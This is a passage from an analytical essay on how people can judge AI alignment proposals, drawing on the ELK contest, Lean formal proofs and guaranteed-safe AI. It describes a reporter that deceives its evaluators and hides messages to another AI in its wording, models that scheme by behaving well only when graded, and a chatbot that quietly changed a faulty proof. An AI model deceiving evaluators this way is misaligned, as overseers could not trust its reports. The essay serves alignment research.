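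Armstrong replied that Soares had misdescribed the work. Having the AI ask questions was a minor part, which Armstrong had repeatedly tried to play down. The main aim was to get the AI to generate several possible extensions of its training goals, at least one of which humans could survive, and then to select a survivable one. This correction matters because a critic now has to ask whether the list would contain a survivable goal and whether the selection would find it. But the correction doesn't remove the obstacle, since something still has to make the system pursue the selected goal after it becomes more capable.

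Soares's colleague Vivek Hebbar set an exercise that makes the test more systematic. Participants choose a proposal and a specific task for the AI, and describe the training in as much concrete detail as they can. They then go through Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, pick the two or three that matter most for this proposal, and work out how each would affect it. Finally, they identify the broadest class of proposals that these problems rule out.

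One participant examined a plan to have a model reason in plain English so that people can read its thoughts. Among the most serious problems the participant found was the assumption that the written reasoning would be the model's real reasoning. That objection is specific and testable. For instance, researchers can edit the written steps and see whether the model's answer changes. But the participant then ruled out every proposal that gave no explicit reason to expect exactly an aligned system, which included every specific training proposal the participant knew of. All of those proposals may be unsound, but a test that rejects everything can't help anyone choose between them, and an evaluator can't tell from its results whether a sound proposal would have passed.

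People who use the obstacle test can also wrongly go from "this plan doesn't obviously overcome the obstacle" to "this plan is doomed". A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment made this complaint about Yudkowsky's list. If no part of a plan deals with the obstacle, the critic has found a gap in the argument for the plan. To show that the plan would fail, the critic also has to show that the obstacle will arise and that nothing in the plan would deal with it, even by accident.

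### Telling a story in which the plan fails

Paul Christiano has described his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment method and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he couldn't think of any plausible story of serious misalignment. He thought even failing would be useful, since it would probably identify simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable.

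A reader objected that there is reason to worry about every method, because nobody can fully control what patterns of thought a system learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. Christiano answered that this wasn't what he meant by a story, which has to describe how something bad happens. That requirement makes the critic's job harder and the author's easier. Unlike a general worry, a story can be answered by showing that one of its events couldn't occur, or by changing the design so that it wouldn't.

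In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, ran a public contest based on this method. The problem was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to answer honestly when it has information its users lack. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show in a room where a diamond sits on a pedestal. The model's internal state might represent a thief taking the diamond and hacking the camera to hide the theft. The developers train another component, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

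The developers want a reporter that translates what the model knows, which the center calls the direct translator. But they might get a human simulator, which predicts what a person looking at the camera feed would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the right answer when people know it, so they score equally well in training. They differ when the camera has been hacked, because the simulator still reports that the diamond is safe. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a joke in which someone asks such a system for an important superintelligent insight, hears that all problems are caused by their outgroup, and is delighted.

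The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for specifying a training method that survived every failure story the organisers had already published, even if it didn't solve the problem. In those stories, the model's picture of the world could be far larger than the human one, and translating between them could take enormous amounts of computation. A model could work out what people would believe before it worked out the truth, and some tampering would leave no trace people could find. Entrants could also argue that some of these conditions were impossible or contradicted each other. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that was new to the organisers and either seemed promising enough or would take a new idea to break.

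The most popular winning idea was to train a second AI to use the reporter's answers in a task, such as guessing the model's internal state, and to reward the reporter when its answers helped. The hope was that the truth would be more useful than a simulated human's opinion. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the reporter could defeat this simply by giving the answers people expect and hiding a message to the second AI in its phrasing. It could also encode a message in its replies to questions whose answers people don't know. Twenty such yes-or-no questions allow 2^20, or about a million, messages. The organisers thought channels like these would essentially always be available, so they gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed in this way.

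Some entrants closed these channels by removing variation in wording and requiring answers to fit together. To break their versions, the organisers needed a more elaborate scenario, in which the reporter constructs a consistent account of the world and encodes its message in details nobody can observe, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The organisers argued that banning questions about the moon would not be enough, because if tampering is possible, many relevant details can't be observed either. They weren't sure a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation. These versions won prizes because the scenario required an extra pessimistic assumption.

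The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the top prize. The organisers could group about 90% of the submissions into a few families according to the failure story that broke them. Sixteen of the credited individuals or teams had proposed some version of the second-AI idea. A critic who understood what those versions had in common could therefore challenge all of them without mastering the details of each.

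Outsiders could also do well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which covered 30 proposals from 25 people, reported that Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 if he hadn't been on the center's board. Karnofsky had read an introductory guide to neural networks but had never worked through a textbook or written his own code, and he estimated that his entries took 20 to 30 hours in total. His success suggests that someone can learn a set of failure stories well enough to work with them without first learning the whole technical field, though he was not a typical outsider.

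The judges still had to rely on opinion. They admitted to many fuzzy judgement calls, slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt plenty of mistakes. It was sometimes unclear whether a story was new or a variation on an old one. One of their prepared replies to people who sent in an outline was that they couldn't easily understand the proposal. A story can only defeat a design that is specific enough for someone to say what would happen in the story, so the rules called for proposals precise enough that readers wouldn't have to wonder what the authors meant.

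Winning a prize also didn't mean that a proposal was sound, since the organisers published failure stories for the prizewinning families too. A failure story doesn't show that a method would fail in practice, because the contest concerned the worst case, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that the situations in its stories might never come up. An evaluator can use the stories to judge how strange the world would have to be for a method to fail. A method that fails whenever a system can choose its own wording is much worse than one that fails only when the system can efficiently invent whole consistent worlds.

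### Trying simple and extreme cases

People often find failure stories by simplifying a proposal or pushing part of it to an extreme. The contest organisers recommended one extreme, which they called "get what you train for". The critic assumes that a model trained to reduce some measure of error deliberately chooses whatever output minimises that measure. The proposal's author must then explain why a model wouldn't learn to do this, or why the method works even if it does.

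This quickly exposes a weakness in another idea from the contest, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The reward seems to favour honesty, since a direct translator says "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" when a thief has hacked the camera, while a human simulator says "yes" both times because the pictures are identical. But the critic can ask what sort of reporter would get the most reward. The Alignment Research Center answered that a reporter could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the pictures. Its answers would vary a great deal but have nothing to do with what happened to the diamond.

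A small example can do similar damage. Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the model's internal state barely changes. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it happen. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers before and after that point, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Marks's entry received $20,000, the largest award of the first round.

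The organisers' counterexample was a model that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the model's internal state but can reverse the sentence's meaning. For this model, the honest reporter is the one whose answers change abruptly, so the penalty could favour the simulator. The organisers hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoided the problem. Readers can follow this objection without knowing the mathematics of the penalty, because it depends only on what the penalty is supposed to reward.

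Extreme values can also test a formula. Take the earlier theorem that an AI never does worse on average by asking its user before acting, where the action was worth +10 or −6 with equal chance. The theorem assumes that the user knows which it is. Suppose instead that the user gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking is then worth

½ × 10(1 − e) − ½ × 6e = 5 − 8e.

If e is 0, this gives the original 5. If e is 1, the user is always wrong and asking loses 3 on average, while doing nothing loses nothing. A critic who tries only these two values can see that the result depends on the user's competence. Solving for e shows that asking is better than acting without asking, which is worth 2, exactly when the user is wrong less than 37.5% of the time.

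An extreme case counts against a proposal only if it lies within the range the author claims to cover. Critics can't fault a plan for supervising the first automated researchers just because it would fail for a system a million times more capable, unless the author says it would work for that system. Similarly, engineers accept bridges that would collapse under a large enough load. Critics can fairly ask for the plan's limit and some reason to think that people would notice before a system passed it.

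### Checking a sample of the steps

Some proposals come with too many steps or experiments for anyone to read. A critic can choose some at random and check those carefully. If 5% of the steps are faulty, the chance that 30 checks find at least one fault is

1 − 0.95^30 = 79%.

But if an argument has 200 steps and only one is faulty, 30 checks have a 15% chance (30/200) of finding it. By the formula for a failed search, finding no fault in 30 checks raises a 20% chance that the argument is sound to 54% if a flawed argument would have faults in 5% of its steps, but to only 23% if it would have a single fault among 200. For a 95% chance of finding a fault, the critic needs 59 checks in the first case and 190 in the second.

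Random sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether an author is generally careless, but it is unlikely to find a single mistake that invalidates an otherwise careful argument. These figures also assume that the critic recognises every faulty step they check. If the critic recognises only half of them, the 79% falls to 53% and the 15% to 7.5%.

The critic can do better by guessing where the fault is likely to be. Suppose a specialist can pick out 40 risky steps, and there is a 70% chance that the single fault is among them. Checking 30 of those 40 gives about a 53% chance of finding it (0.7 × 0.75). In an alignment proposal, the risky steps probably include any that extend a claim about present systems to much more capable ones. The critic should still check some steps at random in case the guess is wrong, and should choose them after the author has finished writing, because an author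 who knows which steps the critic will check can neglect the rest.

Sampling a model's behaviour has a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* tells readers never to assume that a model's average loss, or error, is low because it was low on 100 random inputs. Suppose a model makes no errors except on one input in 1,000, where the loss is a million. Its average loss is 1,000, but 100 random inputs have a 90% chance of missing the problem. A system that behaves badly only when it has a rare opportunity to do serious harm would have a similar pattern of losses.

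No amount of sampling will find a fault that isn't in any single step. Each premise may be plausible by itself even though they can't all be true together, as with the three statements about coins. The author may also have left out an assumption, and a critic who samples only from the listed ones won't find it. The obstacle test and failure stories are better at finding missing assumptions, because they start from something that has to be true for the plan to work.

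### Who is good at breaking things

If an official can't check whether a critic searched thoroughly, the critic's record of finding flaws may help. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* advises people who want to demonstrate competence in computer security, cryptography or alignment to consider exposing technically demonstrable flaws in existing solutions before trying to solve whole problems themselves. The title comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed that anyone can invent a security system they can't break themselves, so their confidence in it means little until they have broken other people's systems.

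A record of finding flaws is evidence that a critic's d in the formula is high. If someone who has found many subtle flaws examines a proposal and finds none, that should raise the probability that the proposal is sound more than a clean report from a beginner would. An author's record matters in the same way, because a proposal has in effect already passed its author's own search for flaws.

A commenter on the entry disagreed, saying that the advice didn't describe modern cryptography, except perhaps cipher design, and was at best debatable for alignment. For ciphers, "we couldn't break it" is usually the best result anyone can hope for, but the commenter thought people could say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. Someone replied that breaking a widely used system brings great prestige throughout computer security, and that the field begins with understanding how to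 break systems.

They were partly talking past each other. A researcher who proves that breaking a system would require solving a famously hard problem has given stronger evidence than a failed search for flaws can, and doesn't need a record of attacks to do so. But few alignment proposals have anything like such a proof. For most of them, a failed search by good critics is about the best evidence available, so the advice seems sound in those cases.

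A critic's track record can still mislead. If 90% of proposals are unsound, a critic who calls every proposal broken will be right 90% of the time. So how often a critic was right matters less than whether they found specific flaws that others had missed and could then demonstrate them. Flaws are harder to demonstrate in alignment than in computer security. A critic who is very good at finding flaws may also be poor at judging which ones are easy to fix.

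There may be too few skilled critics. According to one theory, whoever solved alignment would gain enormous status, so people who build proposals have a motive to overlook their weak points. Critics can't expect such status, because pointing out flaws annoys people, and if everyone believes that most proposals are easy to break, breaking one doesn't impress anybody. The contest partly corrected this by paying for proposals that came with new counterexamples, as well as for those that survived the existing ones.

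### Criticising a version the author never held

Authors often complain, as Armstrong did, that a critic has attacked something they don't believe. Critics who haven't understood the whole design are especially likely to make this mistake, which can ruin an otherwise perfect objection. Suppose an official gives a proposal a 50% chance of being sound, and a critic then conclusively refutes a version of it. If there is a 60% chance that the author holds that version, and the official would learn nothing from a misreading, the proposal still has a 20% chance of being sound. If the critic can raise the chance of having read the author correctly to 95%, the chance that the proposal is sound falls to 2.5%.

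Critics can raise it by restating the view until its holder agrees they have got it right. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version in 2011, the ideological Turing test. A person passes by arguing for a view they reject so well that judges can't tell them from someone who holds it.

Researchers disagree about whether critics should have to pass this test. The graduate student who criticised Yudkowsky's list complained that Yudkowsky didn't seriously engage with the most promising approaches to alignment and, by his own admission, probably couldn't pass the test for them. If that is right, people should discount his view that those approaches are hopeless, because he may be wrong about what they are. Another researcher in the discussion treated Yudkowsky as a source of often interesting and sometimes true claims, and thought the useful response was to evaluate each claim for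 himself. On this view, an objection that identifies a false premise is good whether or not the critic could have passed the test.

A strict rule that critics must first restate a proposal to its author's satisfaction would work badly for the proposals that are hardest to understand. Nobody could criticise a design until they had mastered it, which would leave criticism mostly to people who already liked it. An author could also avoid every objection by rejecting every restatement. If a proposal is confused, there may be no clear version for the critic to restate.

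A critic can avoid most of this by restating only the premise under attack and asking the author whether the plan needs it. Soares would only have had to ask Armstrong whether the plan depended on the AI asking for labels. An author who says no should say what the plan depends on instead, which gives the critic a better premise to attack. This is easier when authors have already listed the premises their plans depend on. When an author won't confirm any premise, the critic can state the objection conditionally, as "if the plan assumes this, it fails for the following reason", and leave others to judge whether the plan could work without the assumption.

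## What a formal proof settles and what it leaves to judgement

Even good critics miss flaws. In mathematics, a computer can rule out one kind of flaw, a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, by checking the whole argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read. The next day, people who had checked it by computer announced in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in it.

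### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a proof assistant. Proof assistants are programs in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define a number as even if it is twice some whole number. Given even numbers a = 2k and b = 2l, they need a whole number whose double is a + b. The number k + l works, because 2k + 2l = 2(k + l). In Lean, the proof is a chain of small steps, each of which applies a logical rule, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

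It doesn't matter how a formal proof was found, even if an AI tried a million wrong ones first. So a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the proof and examine the definitions, the theorem's statement and the kernel, which is the program that checks the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted those lines.

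The people who checked Alpöge's proof also had to make sure the code proved that statement, not a similar-looking one. They put Mathlib's version of the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result, and several kernels written by different programmers accepted the proof.

They used several kernels because a kernel can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes how good AI agents have become at finding such bugs, and links to two reports from August on faults in Lean's own kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one, under close human supervision, along with a proof that everything this kernel accepts is consistent with standard set theory. The official kernel checked that proof, so the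 arrangement is slightly circular. A bug in the software that runs the new kernel could also still cause errors. A translation of the kernel into another programming language reduces that risk, since the software that runs the two versions is unlikely to share the same bug.

### Does a proof have to be readable?

Philosophers argued about unreadable proofs long before AI could write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that it couldn't contain any of them.

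Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that accepting this result changes what mathematicians mean by a proof. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A proof has to be surveyable, which means that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's argument.
3. People therefore believe the theorem because they trust the computer, and their reasons for trusting it are empirical.
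4. So anyone who calls the argument a proof has let experiment into mathematics and changed the concept.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that the first premise is false. On his view, people need to survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but being surveyable isn't what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that year that ordinary proofs also depend on empirical trust. Someone who checks a long calculation by hand relies on their own memory and arithmetic, and has only past experience to show that these are reliable.

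Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was right that people's confidence in the proof of the four-colour theorem depended on a machine. An evaluator therefore has to ask how good that machine is. In 1976 the answer was uncertain, because Appel and Haken had written their programs for this one problem. Nobody formally verified the theorem until 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Since then, confidence in it has depended mainly on a small general-purpose kernel that people have also tested on thousands of other theorems.

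Human referees can also fail to verify a proof that a machine can verify. The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the density of a grocer's pile of oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of about 250 pages and a large amount of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees, who reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't certify it and had run out of energy to continue. Hales then started a project to formalise the proof, which he and more than 20 colleagues finished in 2014.

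### When experts stay divided

Hales's referees agreed with each other, but mathematicians disagreed about Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. In 2012 Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers, more than 500 pages in total, that he said proved it. Take positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor such that a + b = c, and let r be the product of the different primes that divide any of them. Usually r is larger than c, but 1 + 8 = 9 is an exception, because r is 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, such as 1.01, c is larger than r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

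Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading number theorists, spent a week with Mochizuki in 2018. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third paper, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating as identical some objects that it has to keep distinct. He was chief editor of the journal that published the papers in 2021, but he took no part in the review. Most number theorists remained unconvinced, but several people who had spent years on the theory accepted the proof. As with infra-Bayesianism, those people were mostly willing to believe in the theory before they learned it.

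A complete formal proof would end this dispute, because the kernel would either accept Corollary 3.12 or not. But a failed attempt wouldn't end it, since Mochizuki could say that the people formalising his proof had misunderstood him too.

Scholze has used this remedy on his own work. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that in 2019 he finished a proof with so many interacting parts that he wasn't sure it was right. A year later he asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes Lean, whether Lean could be used to check it. Volunteers finished the check in 2022.

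### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

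OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

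None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, which fits the idea that formalisation catches such mistakes. But a paper that comes with Lean code may still be unverified. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Buzzard's blog Xena, sets out the necessary tests and notes that as of mid-November nobody had systematically applied them to these papers. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, 290 of OpenAI's theorems come with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took any Lean code as proof of the headline result would have been wrong about one in eight of the 290 theorems.

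By late November about 42% of the main results had been formalised, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that hadn't been verified in Lean. One of the most striking claims, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood it even now, as relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Mochizuki's proof is in a similar position, except that Mochizuki answers questions and OpenAI hasn't released the model.

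Even a full Lean proof verifies only the theorem, and the paper that people read may contain a different argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A user who saw Lean accept the code might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

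They found similar mismatches in the solution OpenAI published in September to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the matching Lean estimate requires five, so it is weaker. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

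This is a nuisance for mathematicians, but it could be a more serious problem for someone judging an alignment proposal, who may rely on the English explanation to decide when the theorem applies.

### True theorems about the wrong thing

A kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether its definitions match what people mean by the words. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* describes seven small Lean files that all pass an ordinary build. One contains no trick, and the other six appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or that 1 is prime. Automated checks caught the three that relied on an undeclared assumption, a missing proof or a way round the kernel. The other three passed every kernel because their proofs were valid. They changed the meaning of the terms, for instance by defining "prime" to include 1, and only someone who read the definitions would notice.

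Honest researchers can also leave something important out of a definition. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the system that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. Other researchers had already proved that WPA2's procedure for agreeing on a key keeps the key secret. Vanhoef and Piessens replayed a message that made a device install the same key a second time, which reset a counter and allowed them to decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key. The theorem was true, but it didn't cover when a device should install a key.

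### OCB2, a proof with a gap

The encryption scheme OCB2 failed differently, because its security proof contained a mistake. Phillip Rogaway published the scheme in 2004 with a proof that, if the cipher inside it was secure, attackers could neither read messages nor tamper with them unnoticed. OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge messages, and within weeks Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata extended the attack to reading them.

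OCB2 typically splits a message into blocks of 128 bits and encrypts them with a cipher E. It disguises the blocks with masks called 2L, 4L and 6L, which it computes from a secret value L that changes with each message number. The symbol ⊕ means combining two blocks bit by bit, so that x ⊕ x = 0, and the masks satisfy 6L = 2L ⊕ 4L. A message with two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, becomes

C₁ = E(M₁ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(len ⊕ 4L),

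where len is the number 128 written as a block. A message with only one block, M, becomes

C = M ⊕ E(len ⊕ 2L), with the tag E(M ⊕ 6L).

The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if it doesn't match.

Suppose the attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is len. Then C₁ = E(len ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L. Under the same message number, the attacker now sends the receiver the single block C₁ ⊕ len, with M₂ ⊕ C₂ as its tag. The receiver decrypts the block to

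C₁ ⊕ len ⊕ E(len ⊕ 2L) = len ⊕ 2L.

The correct tag for this is E(len ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L) = E(len ⊕ 4L), which equals M₂ ⊕ C₂. The receiver therefore accepts a message that the sender never wrote, and the attacker didn't have to break the cipher or guess anything.

Rogaway's proof that OCB2 is secure relied on a lemma about masked ciphers. The lemma holds only if a mask applied to both the input and output of the cipher is never also applied to the input alone. OCB2 breaks this condition by applying the mask 2L to both input and output for the first block of a two-block message, but only to the input for a one-block message. The lemma was true and the definition of security was reasonable, but the theorem was false.

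The published proof for OCB2 used a lemma without establishing that its conditions held, and human readers missed the error for 14 years. A proof assistant would have caught it, because it requires a proof of those conditions before a lemma can be used. OCB2 failed despite its published proof, while AES has survived attacks without one. So an evaluator should ask whether a computer has checked a proof, as well as whether its definitions are right.

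### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to producing proofs of this kind for AI systems. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate might be an absolute proof or only an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

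Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical tank that starts below 100 degrees. In the world model, the heater adds between 0 and 5 degrees each minute and the tank loses between 1 and 3. The specification is that the temperature never exceeds 100. If the AI can turn on the heater only at 96 degrees or below, heating can bring the tank to at most 96 + 5 − 1 = 100, and above 96 the heater is off and the tank cools. This proof covers every possible sequence of events in the model, including ones no tester would think to try.

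People still have to judge whether the model fits the tank. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too low, the AI may heat the tank when it is actually at 98 degrees and bring it to 102. They also have to judge whether the specification includes everything they care about. This one omits pressure, so the tank could burst at 90 degrees without violating it. They also need some reason to think that the controller in the factory is the same as the one in the proof.

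These judgements limit how much a certificate is worth. If v is the certified bound on the probability of a violation, and w is the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the probability of a violation is at most

v + w.

With v at one in a million and w at 5%, the total is still about 5%. Making v smaller would do nothing useful.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that w will be large for the dangers people worry about most. A proof is about symbols, so applying it to the world requires an accurate model and good measurements of the starting conditions. Nobody has either for problems like predicting the effect of a new molecule on human bodies. He also doubted that AI would improve matters enough before the danger arrived.

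Defenders can answer that every judgement that a system is safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that writing down a world model at least opens those assumptions to criticism. A model can also allow for uncertainty by giving a range for a quantity, as the tank model does for heat loss, or by using a set of probability distributions, as infra-Bayesianism does. While the system runs, people can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller if they diverge. These are good answers for a tank or an electricity grid, but they are much weaker for a system that advises governments or does research, because its effects depend on how people respond to it, and the first sign that the model was wrong might come too late.

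Progress since 2024 has mostly been in writing and checking proofs. Claude's verified kernel is a useful example because it is real software with a specification, a proof and stated assumptions. The Riemann proof suggests that the length of a proof may soon not be an obstacle. This progress weakens Dickson's doubts about how much AI would help with the proofs, but it doesn't affect his main argument, because better proofs don't make a world model accurate.

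Alpöge's proof was also an unusually favourable case for a human evaluator. The proof was huge, but the statement was short, and experts had examined the statement independently of him. A world model for a general-purpose AI might run to millions of lines, and people would have to judge all of them. If the developer's own AI wrote both the model and the proof, the evaluator couldn't accept the definitions or the statement without checking them. The specification has the same problem. Nobody has defined scheming mathematically, so a verifier can't yet prove that a system never schemes.

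### Estimating where nobody can prove

Even when the definitions are clear, it may be infeasible to prove anything useful about how a large neural network behaves. The Alignment Research Center is trying to develop heuristic explanations, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic explanation is an argument that estimates a network's behaviour from its internal structure. It may rely on unproven assumptions, such as that two quantities are unrelated, until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

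One of its researchers illustrates this with the problem of estimating an average. Each whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Someone who samples 1,000 of these numbers might find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, which sum to 40, and estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. The heuristic approach starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the values are unrelated to one another, so its best first guess is 0. Under that assumption, the 1,000 sampled values give no information about the others, so the estimate becomes 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the heuristic estimate is much more accurate here.

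The heuristic assumes that the values are unrelated, and it could have failed badly if they had followed a hidden pattern. The researcher noted that this assumption was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. People used the heuristic before Alpöge's proof gave them better grounds for it.

The center wants to estimate the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, and train the system until that estimate is acceptably low. Tests alone can't provide the estimate because they can miss rare failures. The researchers already have a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does, but it works on average over networks with random weights. For trained networks, the method needs to account for the structure they contain. The researcher admits that they don't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this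 kind, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Someone could also hide the structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, examining the finished network would be hopeless, so the center plans to watch the structure form during training.

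A heuristic explanation leaves more to judgement than a proof does. More information can't undo a valid proof, but one overlooked pattern can completely change a heuristic estimate, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker to confirm that nobody has missed one. An evaluator would need other evidence, such as a record of accurate estimates on networks whose behaviour people already knew.

The center's method also still needs a specification, a mathematically defined function that scores how good an outcome is. This function has to distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that it is better. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

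## Alignment research written by AI systems

Few claims in alignment come with a proof that a computer can check. If AI systems take over more of the research, they will mostly produce experiments, interpretations of experiments and arguments about future systems, and people will have to decide how much to believe. In 2025 Carlsmith examined how people might do this, with the limited target of AI systems that do every part of alignment research about as well as the best human experts. People would then start by judging expert-level work, which should be easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

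### Judging the work and judging how it was made

An evaluator can examine a piece of work directly, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or examine whoever or whatever produced it, which he calls process-focused evaluation. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can try to follow its claims or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review.

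Most real judgements mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be very weak evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs an employee hid on purpose. The review is good enough only if the manager has some other reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

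This weakens Leike's argument that people who can't recognise a good solution are no better off doing the research themselves. Carlsmith points out that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but may not have it for an AI that learned from their approval.

Evidence about how an AI does research can come from its behaviour. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which gives them some idea of how it would do on level 3. Evidence can also come from the model's internals. If these showed people that the model was trying its hardest to do good research, they would have a reason to trust results they couldn't judge.

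A scheming model could defeat the physics test by behaving well whenever people can grade it, so Carlsmith considers detecting scheming especially important. But even without scheming, levels 1 and 2 of the test can't distinguish a model that learned to solve the problems from one that learned to satisfy the graders, as long as the graders are right. The two models behave differently only on level 3, for the same reason that an honest reporter and a human simulator give different answers only when somebody has hacked the camera.

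### Three kinds of research

How far an evaluator has to rely on evidence about the process depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds, which get harder to evaluate in this order:

1. In "number go up" research, the main question is whether some measurement improved, such as how often a model flatters its users.
2. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data and what it predicts.
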